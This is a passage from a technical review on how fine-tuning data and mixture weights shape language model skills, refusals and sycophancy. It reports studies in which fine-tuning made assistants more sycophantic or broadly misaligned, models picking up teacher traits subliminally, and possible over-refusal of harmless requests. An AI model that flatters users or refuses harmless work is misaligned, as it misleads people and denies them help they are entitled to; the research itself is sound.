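The amount of data also affects how much the base model matters. LIMO, a deliberately tiny math dataset, lowered Llama 3.1's math scores. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a very large dataset, raised Llama's math average by 58.5 points to 74.5 and Qwen2.5's by 37.7 points to 77.4. This narrowed the gap between the two models from 23.7 points to 2.9. With a small dataset, the result depends on skills the base model already has, but a large dataset can teach much of the skill itself. Results from training on 1,000 examples may therefore exaggerate how much a dataset's value depends on the base model.

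A large, specialized dataset improved code completion in three model families. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder, StarCoder2 and CodeLlama on the same 100,000 examples of filling in missing code. Exact matches with the correct code rose by 15 to 35 points in all three. Some of that gain came from learning to stop at the right place, because before this training, the models often wrote too much.

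Selections of individual examples seem to carry over less well than whole datasets. According to *InstructDiff* (2026), the examples selected with two different models overlapped three to four times as much when the models came from the same family. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) found that examples chosen with a Qwen model gave Llama 3.2 3B no advantage over a stratified sample. Keeping the mixture derived from Qwen but rescoring the examples with Llama restored the advantage, so the mixture was useful to both models.

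Whether findings about a dataset hold for other base models may depend on how the data is selected. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) picks examples whose internal representations in a selecting model resemble those of the target tasks. It found that the selecting model could come from a different family than the model being trained and still give strong results. Different models may be equally good at identifying relevant text, which is mainly what this method looks for.

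### Model size and training settings

Within one model family, model size seems to change the value of data only moderately. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranked selected subsets by how well Qwen2.5 1.5B performed after training on them, then used the same subsets to train the 7B model. The rankings for the two models had a correlation of 0.82.

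Model size appears to have a larger effect in Tülu 3's preference data. The final mixture for the 8B model includes 19,890 pairs built on persona instructions, and the 70B mixture has the unused WildChat prompts instead. Lambert and colleagues chose each mixture for its average score and its performance on targeted skills, so the difference might mean that larger models need different data.

The experiments are too noisy to support that conclusion. Suppose preference training varies between seeds as much as Tülu 3's SFT did, with standard deviations of about 0.15 points for the 8B model and 1.3 for the 70B. To compare a source's effect at the two sizes, an experimenter needs four models, one with and one without the source at each size. The difference between the two effects then has a standard deviation of

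$$\sqrt{2\,(0.15^2+1.3^2)}\approx1.9\text{ points},$$

and the effects would have to differ by about 6 points for a 90 percent chance of detection. The 14 preference mixtures that Lambert and colleagues tested on the 8B model differed by less than 2 points in total.

A dataset's effect could plausibly depend on model size, though. Tülu 3's best preference mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 points for the 70B model. Lambert and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback helps the larger model less because weaker models wrote most of its responses. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that preference training helps more when the chosen responses are about as good as the student model's own.

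Training settings can also change which data look best. Lambert and colleagues trained an early 70B model on two preference mixtures at two learning rates.

| Learning rate | Smaller mixture | Final 70B mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | 71.2 | 74.4 |

The smaller mixture did better at the higher learning rate and worse at the lower one. Under the same assumption about noise, the reversal is a little under two standard deviations, so it could still be due to chance. But developers usually choose different learning rates for different models, so a comparison between base models can easily pick up the effects of training settings.

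### Random rewards and the Qwen models

The best-known example of a finding that held for only one model family comes from reinforcement learning. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models on math problems but rewarded answers at random instead of checking them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when training rewarded correct answers. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained nothing or got worse with random rewards. Someone who had tested only Qwen could have concluded that the answers in the training data hardly matter.

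Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit, learned in pretraining, of working through problems in Python code, although it can't run the code. Before the extra training, 65 percent of its responses did this, and they were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. After training with random rewards, more than 90 percent of responses contained code. They argue that the algorithm's limit on how far each update can move a response's probability favors responses the model already prefers, even when the rewards are meaningless.

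The increase in responses with code can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy stayed the same among responses with code and among those without, raising the share with code from 65 to 90 percent would add 8.2 points, and raising it to 100 percent would add 11.5. The remaining 10 points or more must come from higher accuracy within one or both groups.

Memorization may explain some of the differences between base models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8 percent. Many of the test questions were evidently in Qwen's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3 8B but no memorization effect in Llama 3.1 or OLMo 2.

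Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mirage or Method?* that competence matters more than contamination. They measured a model's competence by whether it got at least one right answer in several attempts, then trained two models with random and correct rewards. Neither model showed signs of contamination on Operation, a part of the reasoning test KOR-Bench, and both were fairly competent at it.

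| Model and benchmark | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BBH | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, BBH | 38.6 | 32.1 | 49.1 |

Random rewards also helped Llama on Operation and hurt both models on BBH, so their effect doesn't depend only on whether the model is Qwen. Operation appears to have 250 questions, judging by its scores, which would make Llama's 8.8-point gain only about two standard errors. Correct rewards raised every score in the table, so correct answers were useful for both families.

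Neither comparison isolates pretraining, because Qwen and Llama differ in many ways. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, come closer by comparing two checkpoints of the same OLMo 2 7B model, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They generated a fixed set of responses with each checkpoint, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on each set with the same rewards, with 16 runs per combination of checkpoint and response set. They tested the models on newly generated math problems, which rules out memorized answers.

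| Responses written by | Mean gain, end of pretraining | Mean gain, early midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from the end of pretraining | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Checkpoint from early midtraining | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The extra 5 billion tokens are about 0.1 percent of what the model had already seen, yet they changed how it responded to the same data. The first row is weak evidence because one run, which went from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points. In the second row, the best run accounts for only 2.7 of the 13.7 points, so the gain depended less on a single run.

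A low starting score doesn't explain the difference either. Mao and colleagues compared two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5 percent of the problems. With correct rewards, the best runs reached 8.5 percent for one and 55 percent for the other. Base models with the same benchmark score can therefore differ in ways that determine what a dataset will do. These differences could be large between open models because developers put different amounts of instruction data into midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, included instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining.

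### Refusals and sycophancy

Evidence on behaviors other than skills comes mostly from fine-tuning finished assistants. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight assistants on each of 13 datasets, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice, then tested them on unrelated topics. They express the change in each behavior as a fraction of the largest increase possible:

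$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}},$$

where $r$ is the rate of the behavior. A rise in sycophancy from 20 to 55 percent, for example, gives $\Delta=0.44$. The table shows averages over the datasets.

| Model | All eight harmful behaviors, $\Delta$ | Sycophancy, $\Delta$ | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.438 | −6.3 points |
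| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.127 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.223 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.116 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.005 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.173 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.011 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

The same data made Ministral much more sycophantic but barely affected Gemma 3 4B. Refusals rose in all three Gemma models and fell in Ministral, Llama and both Qwen3 models. Model size had no clear relation to the overall effect.

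Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and some differences may have other causes. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, and a less capable model can appear more sycophantic if it can no longer produce the right answer. The result for Qwen3.8 may come from the training method. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA adapters, which could modify attention in only 16 of that model's 64 layers because the rest use a different mechanism. Training all the weights might have produced a larger change.

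However, Ministral isn't more susceptible than other models to every kind of training data. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that student models in several families acquired a teacher model's traits from unrelated data, but a Ministral model didn't. Susceptibility to one kind of data may be a poor predictor of susceptibility to another.

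The same kind of training can make one model refuse less often and another refuse more often. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counted refusals on 14,000 medical prompts before and after fine-tuning models to sound warmer. The count fell from 708 to 56 for Llama 8B and from 633 to 50 for Llama 70B, but rose from 60 to 91 for Mistral Small. The two Llama models refused far more often before fine-tuning, which could explain why their counts changed so much more, but not why Mistral Small's count rose.

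The training objective can matter as much as the model family, and it can determine whether a finding holds across families. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) trained three vision-language models to decline questions that an image couldn't answer. After SFT, all three refused between 84 and 95 percent of such questions. After DPO, Qwen2.5-VL 7B refused 89 percent, but the two InternVL3 models refused only 31 and 40 percent.

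None of these experiments removes a source from a full mixture. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three model families, but each family had its own mixture, so any difference between families could come from the base model, the data, or both. Researchers tested the preference mixture UltraMix on eight models, but testing a complete mixture doesn't show whether each source in it has the same effect on every model.

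The missing experiment on refusals could begin by training Qwen2.5 7B twice, once with Tülu 3's safety data and once without it. This would test whether Qwen's refusals depend on that data as much as Llama 3.1 8B's do. Removing the data had such a large effect on Llama that a single pair of runs should reveal a similar effect in another model.

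## Can mixture weights be learned?

Developers have to choose a share for every source before training, and only a training run shows for certain how good the choice was. The literature calls these shares mixture weights. With shares $w_1,\dots,w_K$ that add up to 1 and a budget of $N$ tokens, the problem is

$$\min_{w}\;L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(N,w)\big),$$

where $\theta^*(N,w)$ is the model that results from training on the mixture and $L_{\text{val}}$ is its loss on held-out data. A developer can also maximize a benchmark score instead.

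Trying every combination of weights quickly becomes impractical. With three sources and weights in steps of one eighth, only 21 mixtures include all three. With the 16 sources of Olmo 3 Think 7B and steps of 5 percentage points, 3,876 mixtures include all 16.

Most teams therefore choose the shares by hand. For Tülu 3's SFT mixture, Lambert and colleagues first listed the skills on which a model trained on the older Tülu 2 data lagged behind leading models. They built the best mixture they could for each skill, ignoring all other scores, to estimate the highest score it could reach. Then they merged these mixtures, added or removed datasets to improve weak skills, and cut down the largest datasets.

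### Fitting a loss curve to small runs

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a few small runs to predict the loss of mixtures they haven't tried. For each domain $i$, such as math, they model the held-out loss as

$$L_i\approx C_i\big(N_i+k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i}+E_i.$$

Here $N_i=w_iN$ is the number of training tokens from the domain, and $N-N_i$ is the number from all other domains. The term $k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}$ converts those other tokens into an equivalent number of the domain's own. As this effective amount of data grows, the loss falls toward a floor $E_i$ at a rate set by $\beta_i$. The method has four steps:

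1. Train a model on equal samples from every domain. In a test with general instructions, math and code, each sample had 660,000 tokens.
2. Change one domain's sample to a third, a half, two and three times its size, and train a new model each time. Three domains take 13 runs in total.
3. Fit the five constants for each domain to its five measured losses.
4. Add up the predicted losses and solve for the shares that minimize the sum at the full budget.

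At the best mixture, moving a token from one domain to another does not reduce the loss, so every domain has the same marginal return. If we ignore transfer between domains, that return is $C_i\beta_iN_i^{-\beta_i-1}$. The fitted values of $\beta_i$ are about 0.05, so each domain's best share is roughly proportional to $C_i\beta_i$. For Llama 3.2 3B, this gives about 44 percent general instructions, 32 percent code and 24 percent math. Math has a substantial share, although it has the weakest effect on the loss, because returns from the other two domains diminish as their shares grow.

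The transfer term is the weakest part of the model. The amount of other data is the same in all five runs for a domain, so $k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}$ is a single constant in the fit. The five runs therefore can't be used to estimate $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ separately, or to tell how transfer grows with the amount of other data. Yet the last step extrapolates to much larger budgets. The formula also pools all other domains, so it can't represent code helping math more than chat does.

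Even so, the resulting shares were close to the best available. Li and colleagues compared them with a grid of 21 mixtures, using four models and budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. With these shares, perplexity was on average 0.66 percent higher than with the best mixture in the grid. The detailed results show that this figure is for overall perplexity, although the abstract describes it as a gap in per-domain loss. The average gap from the best result for each domain is about 1.9 percent. Some gap is unavoidable because the best mixture for one domain usually consists mostly of that domain.

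They also applied the method to the Tülu 3 SFT data, without its non-English and very long examples. For Llama 3.1 70B, the learned shares differ greatly from the original ones.

| Domain | Original share | Learned share | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 16.4% | 19.3% | 3.527 | 3.409 |
| Knowledge recall | 5.8% | 16.9% | 1.880 | 1.774 |
| Math | 57.8% | 12.8% | 1.290 | 1.374 |
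| Code | 13.3% | 10.1% | 1.681 | 1.638 |
| Precise instructions | 2.1% | 15.6% | 2.167 | 2.056 |
| Safety | 4.7% | 25.3% | 2.214 | 2.231 |

The learned shares gave the lowest average perplexity for all three models tested. On six benchmark scores, they had no clear advantage over simple rules.

| Shares | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.1 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
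| Equal tokens per domain | 49.1 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| Equal examples per domain | 47.7 | 60.2 | 68.5 |
| Learned | 50.4 | 63.8 | 68.0 |

The learned shares scored 0.3 and 0.2 points higher than the best simple rule for the Llama models and 0.5 points lower for Qwen. If the noise is similar to that of Tülu 3's SFT, these differences are too small to be meaningful. The larger gain over the original shares at 70B depends on HumanEval, where the learned mixture scored 68.3 and the original only 44.5. Without that benchmark, the original mixture has the higher average, 64.4 against 62.9.

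The IFEval results show most clearly that lower loss doesn't always mean better behavior. For the 70B model, the learned mixture had over seven times the original share of precise-instruction data, and training on it lowered perplexity on held-out examples of that data. Yet the IFEval score fell from 65.3 to 51.2. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had to repeat the small supply of precise-instruction examples many times to fill the larger share.

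### Adjusting shares during training

Other methods learn the shares while a model trains. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, sample all sources equally and multiply each source's loss by its share $\alpha_i$. On average this has the same effect as sampling in proportion to the shares, but $\alpha_i$ is now an ordinary number that gradient descent can adjust. After one training step with learning rate $\eta$, the validation loss depends on the share as

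$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial\alpha_i}=-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,\nabla L_i.$$

The algorithm alternates between training the model for some steps and updating the mixture weights. A source gains weight when its gradient points in the same direction as the validation gradient. This is essentially the dot product behind LESS, applied to whole sources and recalculated throughout training.

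For SFT, Tan and colleagues learned mixture weights for eight domains using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with two math tests as the target. A 7B model trained on the resulting mixture averaged 65.4 on four other benchmarks in math, code and science, compared with 59.9 for the next best method, CLIMB. CLIMB trains many small models on different mixtures and repeatedly narrows the search, which took 117.4 GPU-hours, compared with 2.2 for Tan and colleagues' method.

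Tan and colleagues report problems they met in industrial use. Models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters gave very noisy shares. A penalty meant to stop the shares from collapsing onto a few sources often didn't work, so they recommend a hard limit instead, such as never repeating a source more than three times. The precise-instruction data in the reweighted Tülu mixture would probably have exceeded that limit. They also found some sources matter early in training and others only later, so one final set of shares can't describe the whole run.

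*AutoMixAlign*, a method for preference data, has a different aim. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, try to keep any one task from falling behind. They first train a specialist model with DPO on each dataset. They then train a single general model to match all the specialists:

$$\min_\theta\max_i\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{z\in D_i}\max\{\ell(\theta,z)-\ell(\theta_i,z),\,0\}$$

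Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss on pair $z$ and $\theta_i$ is the specialist for dataset $D_i$. The difference between the two losses is the excess loss. During training, the datasets with the largest excess loss gain weight, through either a larger multiplier on their loss or more frequent sampling. Pairs on which the general model already matches the specialist contribute nothing. The whole procedure takes about twice as many training steps as ordinary DPO.

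The experiments used an open 7B model and three combinations of datasets. Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback served as helpfulness data, CodeUltraFeedback as coding data and SafeRLHF as harmlessness data. The scores are averages over the relevant benchmarks.

| Method | Arena + code | UltraFeedback + SafeRLHF | Arena + code + SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.1 | 31.9 | 39.2 |
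| All data pooled | 35.1 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| Equal sampling | 35.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 |
| AutoMixAlign, changing multipliers | 41.8 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| AutoMixAlign, changing sampling | 40.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

*AutoMixAlign* did best in all three cases, but equal sampling came within 0.6 points of it on UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF. The coding scores are erratic. Adding SafeRLHF to the other two datasets raised the pooled model's MBPP score from 37.8 to 50.0, although it reduced coding's share of the data. With equal sampling, the same addition lowered the score from 36.3 to 27.7. Some of the apparent advantage of adaptive shares may therefore come from unstable baselines.

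A simpler approach for SFT uses one trial run to decide how long to train on each source. Sources overfit at different times, so *mSFT* (2026) records the number of passes $c_i$ after which the model does best on source $i$. One version of the method then retrains from scratch with shares

$$w_i=\frac{c_i|D_i|}{\sum_j c_j|D_j|}.$$

If two sources are equally large but one peaks after one pass and the other after three, the new mixture contains them in a ratio of 1 to 3.

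The best-replicated comparison with a simple baseline comes from reinforcement learning. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B with a fixed, equal mixture of math, logic and science prompts, and with three methods that changed the proportions during training. Each ran with 12 matched seeds. The adaptive methods scored 0.16, 0.45 and 0.61 points higher than the fixed mixture, but all three 95 percent intervals included zero, and the highest upper bound was 1.25 points. Adaptive methods could still help more where sources differ more in size or difficulty.

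### Merging models instead of mixing data

Another way to avoid retraining for every mixture is to train one model per dataset and average their parameters. Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025), in *Merge to Mix*, do this for every possible set of datasets $S$:

$$\tilde\theta(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

One way to choose a mixture is to fine-tune a separate model on each dataset, average the models' parameters for every combination of datasets, and test each merged model on the target task. The data from the best combination is then used to fine-tune a new model. Six datasets have 63 non-empty combinations, but the search needs only six training runs because averaging requires no training.

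The idea assumes that training changes the parameters only slightly, so that the update from a mixture is approximately the weighted average of the updates from its sources. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) uses this approximation to search for pretraining mixtures. The approximation leaves out how learning from one source changes what a model learns from another, so merged models should be better at ranking mixtures than at predicting their scores. *MergeMix* (2026) found this pattern in midtraining, where merged and retrained models ranked mixtures similarly but their scores differed by a consistent amount.

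Tao and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B Instruct with six datasets, most of them Japanese, and nine target tasks. Within a task, the scores of merged and retrained models had an average correlation of 0.57. Similarity between a dataset's text and the target task, a common shortcut, had a correlation of at most 0.17 in either direction. Models trained on the sets the method chose averaged 48.9, compared with 39.5 for a random set and 51.2 for the best set found by exhaustive retraining. Training on all six datasets gave an average of 41.8 when calculated from the nine task scores, though the paper reports 40.3.

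However, the merged and retrained models' scores are identical on six of the nine tasks, as they would be if the chosen "mixture" were a single dataset, with nothing to merge. These six tasks account for nearly all of the gain over training on everything. In most cases, testing the six single-source models would have led to the same choice. The method also picked a separate set of datasets for each task, while an all-purpose assistant needs one mixture for all tasks.

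Merging can also produce the final model. In the three comparisons by Corrado and colleagues, averaging the specialist models gave scores of 39.4, 50.5 and 51.5. Each time, the result was better than pooling the data but worse than *AutoMixAlign*.

### Choosing examples by rule

A team can also set rules for which examples to keep and let those rules determine each dataset's share of the mixture. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) combined Tülu 3's SFT mixture with SmolTalk, which Hugging Face built for small models. They used a Llama model to label every example by task and prompt quality, and they also scored the responses. They found that 95 percent of Tülu consists of single exchanges, with a strong emphasis on math and code, while 70 percent of SmolTalk consists of longer conversations.

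The first test of the rules used a tenth of the data. Keeping only excellent prompts with highly rated responses left about 80,000 examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on HumanEval and IFEval when trained on these than when trained on a sample of either original mixture. The filter had reduced the share of information-seeking prompts to 12 percent, from 25 percent in Tülu and 20 percent in SmolTalk. Adding back 3,000 examples of slightly lower quality from underrepresented tasks raised HumanEval from 48.8 to 51.2 but lowered IFEval further, from 64.4 to 63.9.

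Applying the revised rules to all the data produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. It is 14 percent smaller than Tülu and 27 percent smaller than SmolTalk.

| SFT data | Llama 3.1 8B | SmolLM2 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 50.32 | 35.16 |
| SmolTalk | 51.38 | 35.49 |
| TuluTalk | 51.62 | 35.89 |

For the Llama model, switching to SmolTalk would have given most of the improvement over Tülu, and the remaining 0.24 points are within the noise expected for an 8B model. The safer conclusion is that the rules removed a lot of data without lowering the average.

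The results for preference data are stronger. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used five preference datasets: TuluDPO (Tülu 3's preference mixture), ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. A separate reward model scored both responses in every pair. In the four datasets not devoted to code, the chosen response scored higher in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs.

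The first version of their mixture, UltraMix, kept pairs that met the following conditions:

- The prompt was good or excellent and not very easy.
- The reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one.
- The chosen response's score was above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or the 80th for Code-Preference-Pairs.

Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs. This version did worse than TuluDPO on code and precise instructions, so 17,000 math and code pairs were added under looser rules, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs whose prompts were only of average quality. The final mixture has 190,000 pairs, 30 percent fewer than TuluDPO.

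All eight models tested scored higher with UltraMix than with TuluDPO, by 1.1 to 2.5 points on average over 14 benchmarks. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent gain across models from several developers. But the researchers revised the recipe twice after seeing results on the same 14 benchmarks, so the gain on new tests may be smaller.

None of the 14 benchmarks measures refusals or flattery, and the rules could make either worse. If the reward model scores agreement higher, the second condition removes pairs in which the chosen response rightly disagrees with the user. If it scores longer responses higher, the condition removes pairs in which the shorter response was chosen. This widens the length gap between chosen and rejected responses, which can make models verbose.

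### What does a learned share say about cause?

A source with a large share of the mixture does not necessarily have a large effect on behavior. The single-source results in *AutoMixAlign* are a simple example. A higher ToxiGen score means the model produces less toxic text.

| Preference data | AlpacaEval | ToxiGen | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 51.6 | 30.1 |
| UltraFeedback only | 17.6 | 36.1 | 26.8 |
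| SafeRLHF only | 6.7 | 100.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, sampled equally | 15.5 | 99.9 | 57.7 |

Suppose a developer can choose only among the three mixtures with preference data. The best choice is all UltraFeedback to maximize AlpacaEval, all SafeRLHF to maximize ToxiGen, and half of each to maximize the mean. The data and the model are the same in all three cases, so the best shares depend on what the developer wants as well as on how each source affects the model.

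The shares also don't measure the size of a dataset's effect. UltraFeedback gets no weight when ToxiGen is the target, but removing it from the equal mixture would raise the ToxiGen score by less than a tenth of a point, while removing SafeRLHF would lower it by 64 points. The single-source scores can't predict the mixture's score either. If each score changed in proportion to the shares, the equal mixture would score about 68 on ToxiGen instead of 99.9.

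The share an optimizer gives a dataset also depends on the other datasets in the mixture. If two safety datasets are redundant, it could give 20 percent to one and nothing to the other, although either would teach refusal just as well.

Methods also assign weight for different reasons. *FastMix* gives a source more weight when it helps the target, while *AutoMixAlign* gives more weight to a source the model hasn't yet learned. When Corrado and colleagues combined Chatbot Arena with coding data, the sampling version of *AutoMixAlign* first gave more weight to Chatbot Arena, which had the higher excess loss, and then shifted toward coding as the gap closed. A dataset that the model learns quickly could therefore end up with a small share of the mixture even if a behavior depends on it.

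A source may get most of the weight in a mixture and still hardly affect accuracy. Li and colleagues used their method to find the best mixture for medical questions and got 67.7 percent general instructions and 32.3 percent medical data. The resulting model answered 76.8 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 76.4 percent for a model trained on the same amount of medical data alone.

The choice of target is an even larger problem for refusals and sycophancy. Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts responses like those in its sources, so if a source's responses flatter users, a more flattering model has a lower loss. The fivefold increase in safety data for Llama 3.1 70B has a similar problem. Li and colleagues' safety score averages ToxiGen and TruthfulQA, so the model could have started refusing many harmless requests without lowering that score.

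A developer could instead optimize the mixture weights for the behavior itself. Tan and colleagues report that their attempts to estimate gradients for measures such as refusal rates rarely converged. They recommend using the loss on example responses instead, much as influence functions do. For refusals, the examples would have to include both refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. Data that lower the loss on one kind of example may raise it on the other, so the learned mixture weights would depend on how heavily the developer counts each kind.

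Fitting loss curves requires no gradients, but the method by Li and colleagues takes $4K+1$ training runs for $K$ sources, or 65 runs for the 16 sources of Olmo 3 Think 7B. Each run uses much less data than the full mixture. Leaving out each source in four separate runs would take about as many runs, each on nearly the full mixture, but would directly measure each source's effect on refusals.

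## Does changing the traced data change the behavior?

A developer who has traced a behavior to part of the mixture can test the attribution by editing that part and retraining. If the behavior persists, either the attribution was wrong or something else also contributes to it. Removing data reversed much of the loss of refusals in OLMo 2, but the broadest attempt to do the same with ordinary SFT data mostly failed.

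### A negative result on Olmo 3's SFT data

Rosser and Lee needed to retrain many times, so they built a cut-down version of Olmo 3 Think 7B. They left out SFT examples longer than 8,192 tokens and sampled about 25,000 of the rest, 1 percent of the dataset, keeping each category's share. They then trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the midtrained model. The adapter adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, one with 64 columns and the other with 64 rows. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this requires training about 3 percent as many numbers as training the full matrix.

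They chose seven behaviors that set the SFT model apart from the midtrained one:

- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favoring the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

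For each behavior, Rosser and Lee ranked the data with gradient scores, probes, activation differences and a judge. They removed the top 10 or 25 percent and retrained, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each model's answers to 100 questions per behavior. Apart from refusal, this rarely worked better than removing the same number of examples at random. One model did cite ethical frameworks less after filtering with a probe, but it also scored like the midtrained model on every other behavior, so it had probably just failed to become much of an assistant.

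Removing the 2,500 documents that scored highest for the phrase "your feelings are valid" did not make the model use it less, even though few documents contain similar wording. Only about 50 of the 25,000 documents combine "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", and about 300 contain "feeling" at all. For the both-sides habit, Rosser and Lee also removed increasing amounts of data using the judge's ranking. The habit declined, but no faster than when they removed data at random.

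They next trained models on a single category, either coding problems or reasoning and science problems. Refusal didn't increase. The other behaviors still appeared, though bold type and validating feelings were less prominent. They then took the quarter of the full sample that scored highest for refusal and added it to the coding data, and the model began to refuse. Removing this kind of data therefore weakened refusal and adding it produced refusal, which is good evidence of a causal link.

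Deleting the bold markers didn't reduce the share of answers with bold type, but an answer with one bold heading counts the same as an answer with twenty. The model may therefore have used less bold type overall.

With 100 questions per behavior, the experiments can detect only large effects. If a habit appears in about half of the answers, two models must differ by about 14 percentage points before the difference can be distinguished from sampling error. The experiments therefore rule out large benefits from filtering, but not modest ones.

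The planted test with risky financial advice showed that the scores do work when the responsible data are known and distinctive. But Rosser and Lee removed half of the mixture in this test, far more than in the main experiments. Random removal took out half of the bad advice but left three quarters of the misalignment, so a filter may have to find nearly all the responsible data before a behavior disappears. If half of the documents in a mixture support a habit, even a perfect filter that removes 10 percent of the mixture leaves four fifths of those documents.

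### Was the habit learned in midtraining?

Rosser and Lee favor the explanation that the midtrained model already has one or more assistant personas, or groups of traits that tend to appear together. In this account, SFT makes the model adopt such a persona more consistently, including traits that the SFT data didn't target. Almost any SFT data would then produce the same habits, and removing the examples that display a habit would have little effect on it. This is plausible for Olmo 3 because its midtraining data include instruction data and reasoning traces.

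Two tests support this explanation. The midtrained model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the cut-down SFT model. In the first test, Rosser and Lee counted only usable answers, or started the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay,". Most of its habits moved closer to those of the SFT model, and for some the gap closed entirely. In the second test, they cut off responses from the published SFT model just before a habit appeared and had the midtrained model continue them. It usually produced the same habit. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which SFT seems to have taught.

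Alternatively, SFT may teach the habits through weak effects spread over nearly all the data. A model that writes coding solutions may leave faint traces of its other habits in them, as in subliminal learning. This would also explain why training on code alone reproduced most of the behaviors, and why removing a quarter of the data made so little difference.

To distinguish between the explanations, Rosser and Lee repeated some experiments from a checkpoint saved before midtraining. This checkpoint gave usable assistant answers only 0.6 percent of the time, but after four times as much training, it showed mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings, and training on a single category reproduced less of the full model's behavior. Both changes suggest that midtraining contributes to the failure, but if it were the main reason, filtering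 should have worked much better without it. Either pretraining had already supplied some of the assistant persona, or part of the effect is diffuse.

A better test would be to train two copies of the checkpoint from before midtraining on the same coding problems, each with solutions from a different teacher, where the two teachers have different habits. If each student picks up its own teacher's habits, the habits must come from the solutions. If both students develop the same habits, the persona explanation becomes more likely. The Gemini case described earlier, in which odd behaviors seemed to come from the teacher model, suggests that the choice of teacher matters at least sometimes.

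The negative result is also weaker evidence about Olmo 3 because the training run was cut down. A short adapter run can teach few new habits and may mostly bring out existing ones, while the real model trains on about 90 times as many examples. The published SFT model gave usable assistant answers 98 percent of the time, twice the rate of the cut-down version. Models that scored lower on a habit often scored lower as assistants too, so an apparent reduction in the habit may only reflect less effective training.

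The judge's instructions may also have suited some behaviors better than others. Rosser and Lee gave it a rubric for each behavior, but they also told it to look for compliance, deference, hedging and a lack of skepticism in every case. These signs seem relevant to validating feelings but have little to do with using bold type.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

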